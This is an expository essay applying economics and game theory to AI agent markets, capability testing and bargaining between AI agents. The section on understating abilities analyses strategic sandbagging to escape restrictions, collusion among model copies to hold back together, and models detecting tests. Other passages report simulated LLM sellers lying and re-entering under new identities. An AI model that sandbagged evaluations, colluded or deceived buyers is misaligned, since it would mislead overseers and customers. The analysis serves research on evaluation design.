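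Suppose that only the strong and weak providers in the example are in the market and that buyers pay the full expected value. The weak provider then gains 9.50 − 5.00 = 4.50 from a false claim. If the test costs the strong provider 1, it must cost the weak provider more than 4.50 for buyers to tell the two apart.

Under Mittal's first condition, the test could cost the strong provider as much as 4.50. But the provider's profit before the test is only 1.50, so it would leave the market if the test cost more than that. Mittal's theorem on testing does not include the option of leaving, so a workable test may have to be much cheaper for honest providers than the theorem suggests.

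Even a test that meets both conditions may not change the market, because a pooling equilibrium can survive if buyers ignore the credential. Mittal rules this out by assuming that buyers consider who would gain from taking the test. Only a strong provider would, so buyers should conclude that any provider with the credential is strong. Language models that fall for padded listings may not reason this carefully.

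### Whether identities and dealings last

Repeated dealings can make false claims more costly, because a provider that is caught loses future business. Mittal puts the expected loss at roughly

*δ* / (1 − *δ*) · *p* · *g*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught in each period and *δ* is how much the provider values a payment in the next period relative to one now. If *δ* is 0.9, the loss is 9*pg*, so it exceeds the gain *g* as long as the chance of being caught is above about 11%. If *δ* is 0.5, the loss is only *pg*, which can never exceed the gain.

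This works only if the supplier keeps its identity and expects to go on trading. A supplier with a bad record could publish a new card under a new signing key, and Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so buyers might have no way to connect the new identity to the old one. A supplier could also keep its identity but replace the model behind the agent, in which case the old record may be little help in predicting how the new model performs. Mittal acknowledges both problems and accepts that changes to the protocol may be unable to repair the market if identities are disposable or nobody can check the work.

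*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how sellers treat their reputations. The researchers ran a simulated market five times, using GPT-4o for every buyer and seller. Sellers chose both the true quality of their goods and the quality they advertised. At the fixed prices, a seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality.

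When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted, all of them planned to take advantage of the end of the market, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them, and 63% intended to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these ideas, although Lei and colleagues report that sellers later re-entered the market and listed misdescribed goods.

When ratings were the only check on sellers, buyers bought an average of 45.8 misdescribed products per run, about 13% of all sales. In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the deposit if the claim was false. Misdescribed sales fell to 14.0 per run, about 3% of the total, and both buyers and sellers were better off on average.

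The deposit does not depend on the seller's future, so a seller that plans to leave or change names can still lose it. If buyers challenge a fraction *q* of these claims, a false claim earns 6 − 8*q* on average. Honest selling earns more once *q* exceeds one quarter.

However, the size of the improvement is uncertain. When Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure, there were only 7 to 10 misdescribed sales per run with ratings alone. Deposits made little difference during a simulated price war, reducing misdescribed sales from 9.8 to 8.0. The sellers also chose how good their products were, whereas an agent may be unable to improve its capability before a job.

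### Agents that overstate in good faith

The market can fail even if no supplier lies because, as Mittal notes, a supplier's agent may be overconfident. If all three providers in the example sincerely believe they are right 95% of the time, buyers hear the same three claims as before and again offer 7.33. The strong provider then leaves, followed by the middling one.

Penalties work much less well against this kind of error. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a warranty on a used car, which costs the seller of a good car little because it seldom has to pay out. A similar rule for agents could charge any provider that claims 95% a penalty *F* for each failed job. With only the strong and weak providers in the market, the results depend on what the weak one believes:

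| Provider | Belief about its success rate | Expected penalty per job | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% (correct) | 0.05*F* | leaves if *F* is above 30 |
| Weak, knows its type | 50% (correct) | 0.50*F* | stops claiming 95% if *F* is above 9 |
| Weak, overconfident | 95% (wrong) | 0.05*F* | stops claiming 95% only if *F* is above 90 |

Any penalty between 9 and 30 makes a weak provider that knows its type tell the truth and still leaves the strong provider with a profit. No penalty achieves both with an overconfident provider, because the strong provider would leave at a penalty far smaller than the one needed.

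With a penalty of 20, the overconfident provider would still lose an average of 2.50 on each job. It might eventually run out of money, or its supplier might notice the losses. But then the penalty is just an expensive way for the supplier to learn that the agent fails half the time.

Giving buyers the agent's past results is more direct, because the agent's beliefs no longer matter. Giving the results to the agent is less dependable, since some models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment learned little from their failures. Neither kind of feedback helps at the start, when there are no results to share. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) predicts that this will make adverse selection a particular problem for new agents.

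Penalties can also fail when false claims are not honest mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' market, a merchant that drew complaints lost reputation and therefore sales, but this penalty alone barely changed the share of features that merchants invented. The researchers then added a note after each fall in reputation, telling the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama models, and by 17 and 34 points for two models from OpenAI and Google.

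Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, but they also report that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change. The experiment still suggests that a penalty has little effect on a language model that doesn't connect the loss to its own claims.

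Larger penalties can hurt honest merchants, because buyers sometimes complain by mistake. A strong penalty that counted every complaint cost honest merchants 9% of their sales. Yang and colleagues avoided this loss by ignoring complaints up to the level that an honest merchant would normally receive. However, this allowance also lets dishonest merchants invent a few features without drawing enough complaints to trigger a penalty.

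## When an AI system gains by understating its abilities

A supplier can list any skill on an agent card, but test results are harder to inflate. If the planner asks for a working repair to a difficult fault, an agent that lacks the skill can't supply one. A strong agent can still fail on purpose, and it may gain by doing so if a good result would bring tighter restrictions or harder work.

### Why a strong agent can pass for a weak one

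Economists use the term *hard evidence* for proof that an agent can withhold but not forge. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studied mechanisms in which the messages an agent can send depend on its true type. Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems through a *verification order*. They write *t* ⊵ *t̂* when an agent of type *t* can pass every test that type *t̂* can pass. Type *t* can then pose as *t̂*, but *t̂* cannot pose as *t* if *t* can also pass some test that *t̂* would fail.

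In the paper's main illustration, *t* ranks above *t̂* if *t* can take every action that *t̂* can and has information at least as good for every decision. An agent that can find a fault from the error logs can therefore act as if it couldn't. Many pairs of agents are unranked. For example, if one agent can repair only payment code and another can repair only databases, neither can pose as the other.

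The order assumes that weak agents cannot cheat. A weak agent might pass a real test if its training data included the answers, or if it secretly sent the questions to a stronger model. Mittal's model of agent markets instead allows weak providers to fake a credential at a cost.

Poor self-knowledge is also less of an obstacle to understating, because an agent that cannot predict which faults it will repair can still choose to fail.

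### Lying and then disobeying

Hard evidence can invalidate the revelation principle, which allows a principal to consider only mechanisms with honest reports. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) recounts an example from Green and Laffont that fits the planner's situation well. Suppose agents are weak, middling or strong, and any agent can cram for a test to score at most one grade above its ability. Every agent wants broad access to the code, but the planner wants to give it only to middling and strong agents.

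The planner can give access to middling agents but not weak ones by requiring a "strong" score, which only the middling agents can reach by cramming. But this works only because middling agents misreport their type. If the planner accepted an honest "middling" score, weak agents would cram for that score and get access too. No mechanism that relies on honest scores achieves the planner's goal.

Bergemann and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the order is transitive, and the revelation principle holds under this assumption. If weak agents can pose as middling and middling agents as strong, then weak agents can also pose as strong. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that Green and Laffont's own condition for the principle may be too restrictive. Strausz restores the principle differently, by letting the principal ask for a claim and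 then specify the evidence that must come with it. An agent that says it is middling would have to produce a "strong" score, so middling agents could report their type honestly and weak agents would still fail.

With the principle in place, the principal has fewer lies to deter, because weak agents cannot claim to be strong. But Bergemann and colleagues' agents also choose what to do after they report, so a mechanism must deter an agent from lying and then disobeying. Suppose a strong agent faces these payoffs:

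| Strong agent's report | Follows instructions | Ignores instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "strong" | 10 | 8 |
| "weak" | 9 | 12 |

An agent gains nothing by only misreporting its abilities or only disobeying instructions, but it gains 2 by doing both. A planner that checked for each kind of misconduct separately would therefore find no problem. The agent could have this opportunity if the planner left its deployment system unguarded because it believed a weak agent could not use it. The planner should forbid agents that report weakness from using the system, even if truly weak agents could never use it.

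### When stronger systems get less freedom

Developers often test an AI system to decide what it may do. Bergemann and colleagues cite safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that tie the conditions for deployment to a model's measured capabilities. They ask how such a policy should work if the system chooses its score strategically.

In the model, a situation requires an action of size *θ*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the planner, *θ* could be the size of the code change needed to fix the fault. The system observes *θ* and makes a change of size *a*. The human's loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so the human wants a change of size *θ*. The system prefers a change of size *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Its capability *c* is the largest change it can make, and the human can set a cap below *c*.

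The ideal cap is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*. Suppose the human sets a cap of *k*. The system makes a change of size *θ* + *b* when *θ* is below *k* − *b*, and of size *k* when *θ* is above it. The best single size for the capped cases is their average *θ*, which is (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. Setting this equal to *k* gives *k* = 1 − *b*. A system that cannot make a change that large is limited by *c* instead.

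Bergemann and colleagues then let bias vary with capability. Two of their cases give these ideal caps:

| How bias varies | Capability | Bias | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Falls: *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c* | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If bias rises with capability, the stronger system gains by posing as the weaker one, because it then gets a cap of 0.78 instead of 0.70. Its average loss, measured from its own preferred action, falls from 0.072 to 0.047. If bias falls with capability, the stronger system would get a tighter cap by posing as the weaker one. The weaker system would do better with the looser cap but cannot pass the test for it.

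Caps must not fall as reported capability rises, or some system can get a looser cap by scoring lower. When bias falls with capability, the ideal caps already follow this rule, and the human does as well as if capability and bias were known. When bias rises with capability, Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing doesn't help the human in their model, because one cap for everyone works just as well. When systems of middling capability are the most biased, some of them share a cap, while the strongest systems can prove their strength and get a looser one.

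The human's loss from using one cap depends on how steeply bias rises. If capability is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, the best common cap in the rising case is about 0.75. The human's average loss from the strongest system is then only about 1% higher than under that system's ideal cap, compared with a third higher with no cap. If bias instead rose from 0 to 0.5 over the same range, the best common cap would be about 0.66, and the loss from the strongest system would be 13% higher than under its ideal cap.

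These results assume that the human knows exactly how bias varies with capability. If two equally capable systems had different biases, the human could not use a capability test to tell them apart, even if both systems did their best on it.

The human in this example is also limited to setting caps. Bergemann and colleagues' more general conditions allow rewards too, which make the problem easier. If the two systems in the rising case were the only ones, a bonus worth slightly more than 0.025 to the stronger system would make up for its tighter cap. The weaker system could not claim the bonus because it could not pass the test. But it is difficult to find a reward that a deployed AI system values, if it can be said to value anything.

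### How far an agent holds back

Posing as a weaker system has no cost of its own in the permission example. In practice an agent might lose something by doing badly on a test, such as a reward for correct answers. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models this case. An agent with capability *η* chooses a score *a* no higher than *η* and pays a cost of (*η* − *a*)²/2 for holding back. The evaluator takes the score into account with probability *ω*. When it does, each extra point of score lowers the agent's chance of later deployment by *ν*. Deployment is worth *B* to the agent, and *δ* is the weight it puts on the future. The agent's best score is

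*a* = *η* − *δBων*,

or zero if this is negative.

With *δ* = 0.9, *B* = 1, *ν* = 0.5 and a score that always counts, every agent holds back by 0.45. An agent with capability 0.8 scores 0.35, and one with capability 0.6 scores 0.15. An evaluator that knew these parameters could add 0.45 to each score to recover the true capability. But agents with capability below 0.45 would all score zero, so the evaluator could not tell them apart.

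Scores can still separate agents, even though high scores bring less deployment, because each further step of holding back is a greater loss to the agent than the last. Agents would hold back less if the evaluator used the scores less. If the score counted only half the time, they would hold back by 0.225. If it never counted, they would do their best, but the evaluator would not be using what it learned.

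### Good results now, harder targets later

Economists studied a similar problem in planned economies long before anyone tested AI systems. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A firm that does well earns more now but gets a harder target next time, so it may hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Workplace studies since the 1930s have described workers restricting their output, and sales staff face the same incentive if a good year raises their quota.

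Suppose a strong agent can repair 10 faults a day and a weak one 6. During a one-day trial, the planner pays $1 for each repair above a quota of 4. For the next five days, the quota is the number of faults the agent repaired in the trial, with a minimum of 4. A strong agent that does its best earns $6 in the trial and nothing afterwards, because its quota is now 10. If it repairs only 4 faults in the trial, it earns nothing that day and then $6 a day, for a total of $30. A weak agent earns $2 by doing its best and $10 by holding back. Both therefore repair 4 faults in the trial, and the planner cannot tell them apart.

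If the planner could promise to keep the quota at 4, both agents would do their best from the start. But once the planner has seen a strong agent repair 10 faults, it can save money by raising the quota. In their results on caps, Bergemann and colleagues assume that the human sticks to the announced rule, and they leave the case in which the human revises it to future work.

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a planner that cannot commit in this way. They find that, to get firms to reveal what they can do, the planner may pay more for extra output than would be best in a single period. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, find that the ratchet effect leads to extensive pooling. In their model, no first-period scheme has an equilibrium in which a firm's results fully reveal its type.

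It is less clear how far this applies to AI agents. Software doesn't tire, so a higher quota may be no burden to an agent unless its instructions or training give it a reason to avoid work. The ratchet effect applies more naturally to the agent's supplier, which pays for computing time. If a supplier shows that its agent can repair faults cheaply, the buyer may offer a lower price in the next contract. Competition among buyers would make this less likely, because a supplier with a good record could sell its agent's services to another buyer.

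### Several agents doing the same work

A planner with several agents can weaken the ratchet effect by comparing them. Suppose A and B are both strong, and the planner sets each agent's quota from the other's trial result. A's own result then no longer affects its quota. A's total pay depends on both results:

| | B repairs 10 in the trial | B repairs 4 in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs 10 in the trial | $6 | $36 |
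| A repairs 4 in the trial | $0 | $30 |

Whatever B does, A earns $6 more by doing its best, and the same is true for B. But each earns $6 if both do their best and $30 if both hold back. With the comparison, neither agent gains by understating its ability alone, but both gain if they do it together.

Comparison also requires agents of similar ability. If B were weak, A's trial result would give B a quota of 10, which it could never meet. The planner would need to know something about the agents' abilities before choosing a fair comparison.

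Competition for future work has a similar weakness. In another of Tian's models, two agents compete for one later deployment, and the better performer in the first period is more likely to get it. Performing at level *a* reduces an agent's payoff by *a*²/2, and agent A's chance of deployment is ½ + *μ*(*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>B</sub>). Both agents then perform at *δBμ*, where *B* is the value of deployment and *δ* is the discount factor. With *δ* = 0.9, *B* = 1 and *μ* = 0.5, they perform at 0.45, which reduces each agent's payoff by about 0.10.

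Because the agents perform equally well, each still has an even chance of deployment, the same as if neither had made any effort. Tian does not analyse collusion, but the agents could clearly avoid that effort by holding back together.

An agreement to hold back is hard to sustain if the agents meet only once, because each gains by breaking it. It is easier to sustain if they meet repeatedly, since an agent that breaks it can expect the other to stop holding back too. Copies of one model might not need an agreement. If they receive the same instructions and tend to make the same choices, they could all hold back without communicating. The planner could mix models from different suppliers to make this less likely, or reward agents for revealing what others can do.

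### Whether present models do this

Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which leading models scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the tested ability. They also cite findings that evaluators can have difficulty bringing out hidden abilities.

These results are consistent with strategic understating, but the models may simply have been responding to the prompt. A model could take a statement that high scores will have bad consequences as a hint that the person wants a low score. The note about reputation in Yang and colleagues' simulated market raised a similar doubt. Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt.

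Evaluators could vary the stakes here too while keeping the wording as similar as possible. A model that is following a hint should respond more to changes in wording than to changes in the stakes.

Most tests also don't include an explanation of what a high score will lead to, so a strategic model would have to infer this. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can tell tests from real use well above chance. But recognising a test is easier than knowing how the developer will use the result, and a model that guesses wrong might understate its abilities when a high score would have helped it.

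Selection could also lead a system to understate its abilities without such reasoning, because developers are less likely to restrict or retrain a version whose dangerous skill doesn't show up in tests.

The remedy depends on why A holds back. If a misleading hint in the prompt is the cause, an evaluator can remove it by rewriting the prompt. If A holds back because a high score would be bad for it, the developer has to change the consequences of a high score. If A's supplier has told it to hold back, the supplier's incentive has to change.

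## Bargaining and conflict when strength is private

In the examples so far, a planner or a buyer set the terms and the agents responded. Agents from different suppliers may also have to negotiate terms with each other, such as how to split the payment for a joint job. If they can't agree, they may end up in a contest that leaves both worse off than a deal would have. Political scientists who study this problem in disputes between countries give private information about strength as one of the main reasons the two sides fail to agree.

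### Why rational parties fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why wars happen. War is costly, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>. A expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Any settlement that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both than war.

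Fearon gives the example of two people who can either agree on a split of $100 or pay $20 each to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. The argument assumes that the parties can divide the stake and don't enjoy gambling.

An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops the two sides from finding or keeping such a settlement. Fearon finds two convincing answers. First, a country may be unable to commit to a deal. If A is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so B may prefer to fight now. Second, each side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and gains by misrepresenting it. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but he thinks side payments or lotteries could usually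 solve them.

Ignorance alone would not cause a war, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. But each also wants a good deal, and may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or conceal it to keep the advantage of surprise.

Fearon's example of concealment is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own reformed army. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely announced that its army was good. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

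### An offer that a strong agent refuses

The same problem can arise between two agents. Suppose A and B have a joint job that pays 1 and must agree on how to split the money. If they don't agree, they fight, meaning that each does the whole job separately and the buyer pays only for the better result. Fighting costs each of them 0.1 in wasted work. B wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. B knows its type, but A knows only the probability of each type. A makes one offer, which B can accept or refuse.

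| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| B's expected payoff from fighting | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A's expected payoff from fighting | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Shares for B that neither side would fight over | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

If A knew B's type, it could always find an offer that B would accept. But the bargaining ranges for the two types don't overlap. An offer of 0.6 satisfies both types and leaves A with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 satisfies only a weak B, so A keeps 0.8 if B is weak and gets an average of 0.2 from fighting if B is strong.

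If *q* is the probability that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q* to A. This is more than the 0.4 A expects from the high offer whenever *q* is below two thirds. At even odds, for example, the low offer is worth 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer and fights every strong B, even though each fight wastes 0.2 that they could have shared.

Higher costs of fighting make A more cautious. If each side's cost were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would make the low offer only when *q* was below one half.

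B can't prevent the fight by saying that it is strong. A weak B would say so too, because it gets 0.6 if A thinks it is strong and only 0.2 if A thinks it is weak. If any statement led to a better offer, every weak B would make it, so A would learn nothing from it and would go back to offering 0.2. Under the shared-reward scheme described earlier, a weak agent had a reason to admit its weakness because it gained when a stronger agent did the work. Here, whatever B gains from a better offer comes out of A's share.

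Fearon proves a more general version of this result for a country whose costs of fighting are known only to itself. If making an announcement doesn't itself affect the country's payoff, and its opponent doesn't choose demands at random, announcements don't change the risk of war.

A costly signal can be more informative if a weak party would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include moving troops and making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. But such signals often work because they make war more likely, which a weak country fears more. B could similarly show its strength by starting the whole job alone before the talks, since starting early is a better investment for an agent that expects to win. Some of the work would then be wasted before the two sides reached a deal.

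### What better bargaining rules can achieve

A mediator with a fixed rule might do better, since A's freedom to make a low offer is part of the problem, but A would not always accept a rule that always avoids a fight. Any such rule has to give strong and weak B the same average share, because otherwise B would claim to be whichever type got more. That share must be at least 0.6, or a strong B would fight, so A gets at most 0.4. Fighting without making an offer is worth 0.6 − 0.4*q* to A, so A would accept the rule only if *q* is at least one half.

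When *q* is between one half and two thirds, a mediator could therefore prevent fights that A's own offers would cause. If *q* is below one half, no rule that both sides would accept can always keep the peace unless B can prove its strength or someone else contributes money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a similar limit for trade. A seller owns one item that a buyer may want, and each knows only what the item is worth to them. The item should change hands exactly when the buyer values it more. No mechanism can always achieve this while also meeting three other conditions: honesty is an equilibrium, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

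The seller gains by overstating the item's value and the buyer by understating it. A mechanism has to leave each of them enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, and the trade doesn't produce enough to pay both. The seller could be an agent that does a repair for another agent at a private cost. If stronger agents have lower costs, an agent that overstates its cost also understates its capability.

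Myerson and Satterthwaite analyze a case where the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the best possible mechanism, the item changes hands only when the buyer values it at least 0.25 more than the seller does. About 44% of worthwhile trades then fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible gains. An outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average to make every worthwhile trade happen, which is as much as the two sides would gain from trading.

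The theorem requires that the two ranges of values overlap and that every value within each range is possible. Its conclusion can fail when there are only a few types. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the item is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the example with A and B, where the limit comes from the particular numbers.

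### Overconfidence on both sides

Agents can also fail to agree because they honestly misjudge their chances. If each agent would lose 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting, an agent that expects to win with probability *p* will accept no less than *p* − 0.1. If A's and B's estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2, no split satisfies both. Accurate estimates would add up to 1, so agreement fails if each agent overestimates its chances by slightly more than 10 percentage points.

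The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident by 34 to 55 points when they judged their finished software repairs. They were estimating whether they had succeeded at a task, not whether they would beat a rival. An agent that is equally optimistic about its rival's work might still estimate its chances of winning quite well. But agents that are optimistic mainly about their own work could turn down good deals without trying to deceive anyone.

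Fearon raises a similar doubt about his own explanation. If private information about military strength often mattered, rational leaders should lower their estimates of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. He knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way. He suggests that disagreements about relative power may come less from private information than from differences in how people analyse a complicated situation.

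### When strength can be proved

If B could prove that it is strong, A would not have to rely on B's word. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the possibility of proof can be enough to reveal everyone's type. Clifton applies this *unravelling* argument to conflict in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022).

Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and A makes better offers to opponents it thinks are stronger. If B stayed silent whatever its chance, A would estimate the chance at 0.5, so B does better by proving its chance when it is 0.7. Silence then implies a chance of 0.3 or 0.5, and A lowers its estimate for a silent B to 0.4. This gives B a reason to prove its chance when it is 0.5 too. B therefore stays silent only when its chance is 0.3, and A can infer that chance from the silence.

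With the two original types, a strong B would prove its strength and get 0.6, and A would offer a silent B 0.2, so nobody would fight. However, a strong B gets 0.6 from fighting anyway, so it would not prove its strength if doing so took even a small amount of resources. A could promise 0.65 to any B that proved its strength, but after seeing the proof A would be tempted to offer only 0.6, which resembles the ratchet effect.

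Unravelling also requires A to know that B could have proved its strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites economic models in which some information stays hidden because disclosure is costly or because others can't tell whether a silent party had any proof. B's supplier might say nothing because it has never run a suitable test, and A would then be wrong to take the silence as a sign of weakness.

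The argument also fails when an agent gains by seeming weak, as in the earlier case where stronger systems face tighter restrictions. A strong agent can then withhold proof of its strength, and a weak one cannot prove its weakness, so an observer learns nothing from silence. If full inspection could prove weakness as well as strength, weak agents would volunteer for it and unravelling would work in the opposite direction.

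Proving strength can also expose a vulnerability. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which one country doesn't know whether its opponent's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the opponent's weak point. The country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by a sneak attack on the right one, so it won't guess. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also learn where the weak point is. A strong opponent may therefore refuse inspection, and if the first country thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, the two go to war.

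The same could happen to B if it had to prove its strength by showing A its instructions and tools. Suppose A could use what it learned to reduce B's payoff by 0.3. A strong B that accepted an offer of 0.6 would end up with 0.3, half of what it expects from fighting. It would therefore stay silent, and A couldn't treat silence as a sign of weakness. If B were equally likely to be strong or weak, A would go back to the low offer and fight every strong B.

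Clifton points out that unravelling would work again if the stronger party could prove its strength without revealing the vulnerability. B might do this by solving a sample task while keeping its method secret, or perhaps with a cryptographic proof.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose another solution, in which B reveals its type only if A has committed not to misuse the information. Each party submits a *commitment device*, which could be a computer program. The device inspects the other parties' devices, then determines whether to disclose its owner's type to each other party and what action to take.

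The devices could get stuck waiting for each other's decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton's basic construction avoids this by having each device check only whether the others are the devices that the plan specifies. If they are, all parties disclose their types and carry out the plan. If one party has submitted a different device, the others withhold their types from that party and punish it.

In the example, the plan could give a strong B 0.7 and a weak B 0.3, and forbid A from exploiting anything it learns. Each type of B would get 0.1 more than it would from fighting, and A would also gain 0.1 on average. If A submitted a device that left it free to exploit the information, B's device would reveal nothing and fight.

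This plan would fail under the ordinary rules of mechanism design, because a weak B would report that it was strong. Here B's device can only disclose its true type or withhold it. A weak B that withheld its type would end up in a fight worth 0.2 to it, less than the 0.3 share it gets by disclosing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, the usual name for a result that describes every payoff the players could get in some equilibrium. With these devices, the possible payoffs are exactly those that meet two conditions:

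- The payoffs are feasible, which means that some joint plan produces them. The plan can depend on everyone's type and on a random signal that all players see.
- Each type of each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others joined forces to punish it without revealing their types to it.

Françoise Forges had proved a similar theorem for devices that can make conditional commitments but can't disclose types. Her theorem adds incentive compatibility as a third condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop this condition, which makes efficient outcomes possible even in cases like Myerson and Satterthwaite's.

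The theorem shows which deals the parties could sustain, but not which one they will choose. A strong B would accept any share from 0.6 up, and A would prefer to give it 0.6 instead of 0.8. If each party submits a device that accepts only that party's preferred split, they fight even though both devices can verify strength perfectly. Clifton treats such incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict that disclosure can't remove.

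### Programs that read each other

The basic devices cooperate only with the exact devices in the plan. Early work on *program equilibrium*, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code, had the same limitation. It centred on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can sustain cooperation if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes these early constructions as brittle because even a harmless difference in the code prevents cooperation.

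Later programs respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. Some search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Others simulate the other program, but two programs that simulate each other could run forever. Caspar Oesterheld's program usually simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action, but with a small probability *ε* it cooperates without simulating, so the chain of simulations eventually ends.

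DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this method to private information. Their program simulates the other programs to check whether they would disclose their types and follow the plan. If they would, it does the same, and if not, it usually punishes them. A shared random signal makes all copies of the program cooperate without checking at the same time. The programs can't detect how deep they are in the chain of simulations. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

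This flexibility makes the program slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that a player can gain at most

*u* · [1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1]

by submitting a different program, where *u* is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. If *ε* is 1%, this is about 2% of *u*, and if *ε* is 5%, it is about 11%.

### Whether AI systems could use inspection to avoid conflict

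Clifton suggests that artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broad abilities comparable to those of people) could let their opponents inspect copies of them to check what they can do and what they have committed to doing. AI systems can be copied because they are software, whereas countries can't hand over copies of their governments for study.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest protecting secrets by putting the copies in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the commitment devices had decided. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

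The main objection is that an agent can't easily tell whether the code it has seen is the code that runs. B could hand over an edited copy and keep using the original, or run other versions that A doesn't know about. A signature on the file would show who supplied it, but not which program later runs. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle. A trusted company could run both agents on its own computers and confirm which code they run, but commitment devices were attractive because they needed no trusted third party to make or enforce the deal.

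Even a genuine copy may be hard to understand. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that commitments may be buried in a neural network's parameters, and that separately trained agents may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. A could run the copy on sample problems instead of reading it, but the copy might recognise the test and behave differently. B's supplier could also change B's instructions and tools after the inspection.

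DiGiovanni and Clifton say plainly that today's AI systems lack the transparency and the power to commit that their model requires. They present it as an ideal to work towards. Clifton expects more capable systems to overcome some of the obstacles, but gives three reasons why conflict might continue:

- Building a more transparent system may take time, and a system that does so could fall behind its rivals.
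- Systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they are able to inspect each other.
- Some facts about willingness to fight may be too complex to verify at a reasonable cost.

Partial progress could even make things worse. If commitments became more credible while strength stayed private, parties might make more threats and then have to carry them out.

Some theoretical evidence suggests that imperfect inspection can still help. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full access to another program's code a strong assumption. In their model, each program instead receives a more or less precise belief about which program it faces. An agent might get such a belief by asking the other agent questions or by learning which family of models the other agent belongs to. In their Prisoner's Dilemma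 experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation could last in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in a process where programs with higher payoffs became more common.

However, these programs knew the payoffs and were uncertain only about each other's code, so the experiments don't show that partial inspection would settle a dispute about strength. The experiments also used formal programs, so researchers need separate experiments to learn how language models bargain.

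### When knowing each other's strength raises the risk

Perfect knowledge of each other's strength can sometimes be harmful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argue this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models a race to build a powerful AI system. The players are development teams, not AI systems, and a team's capability is its skill at building the system.

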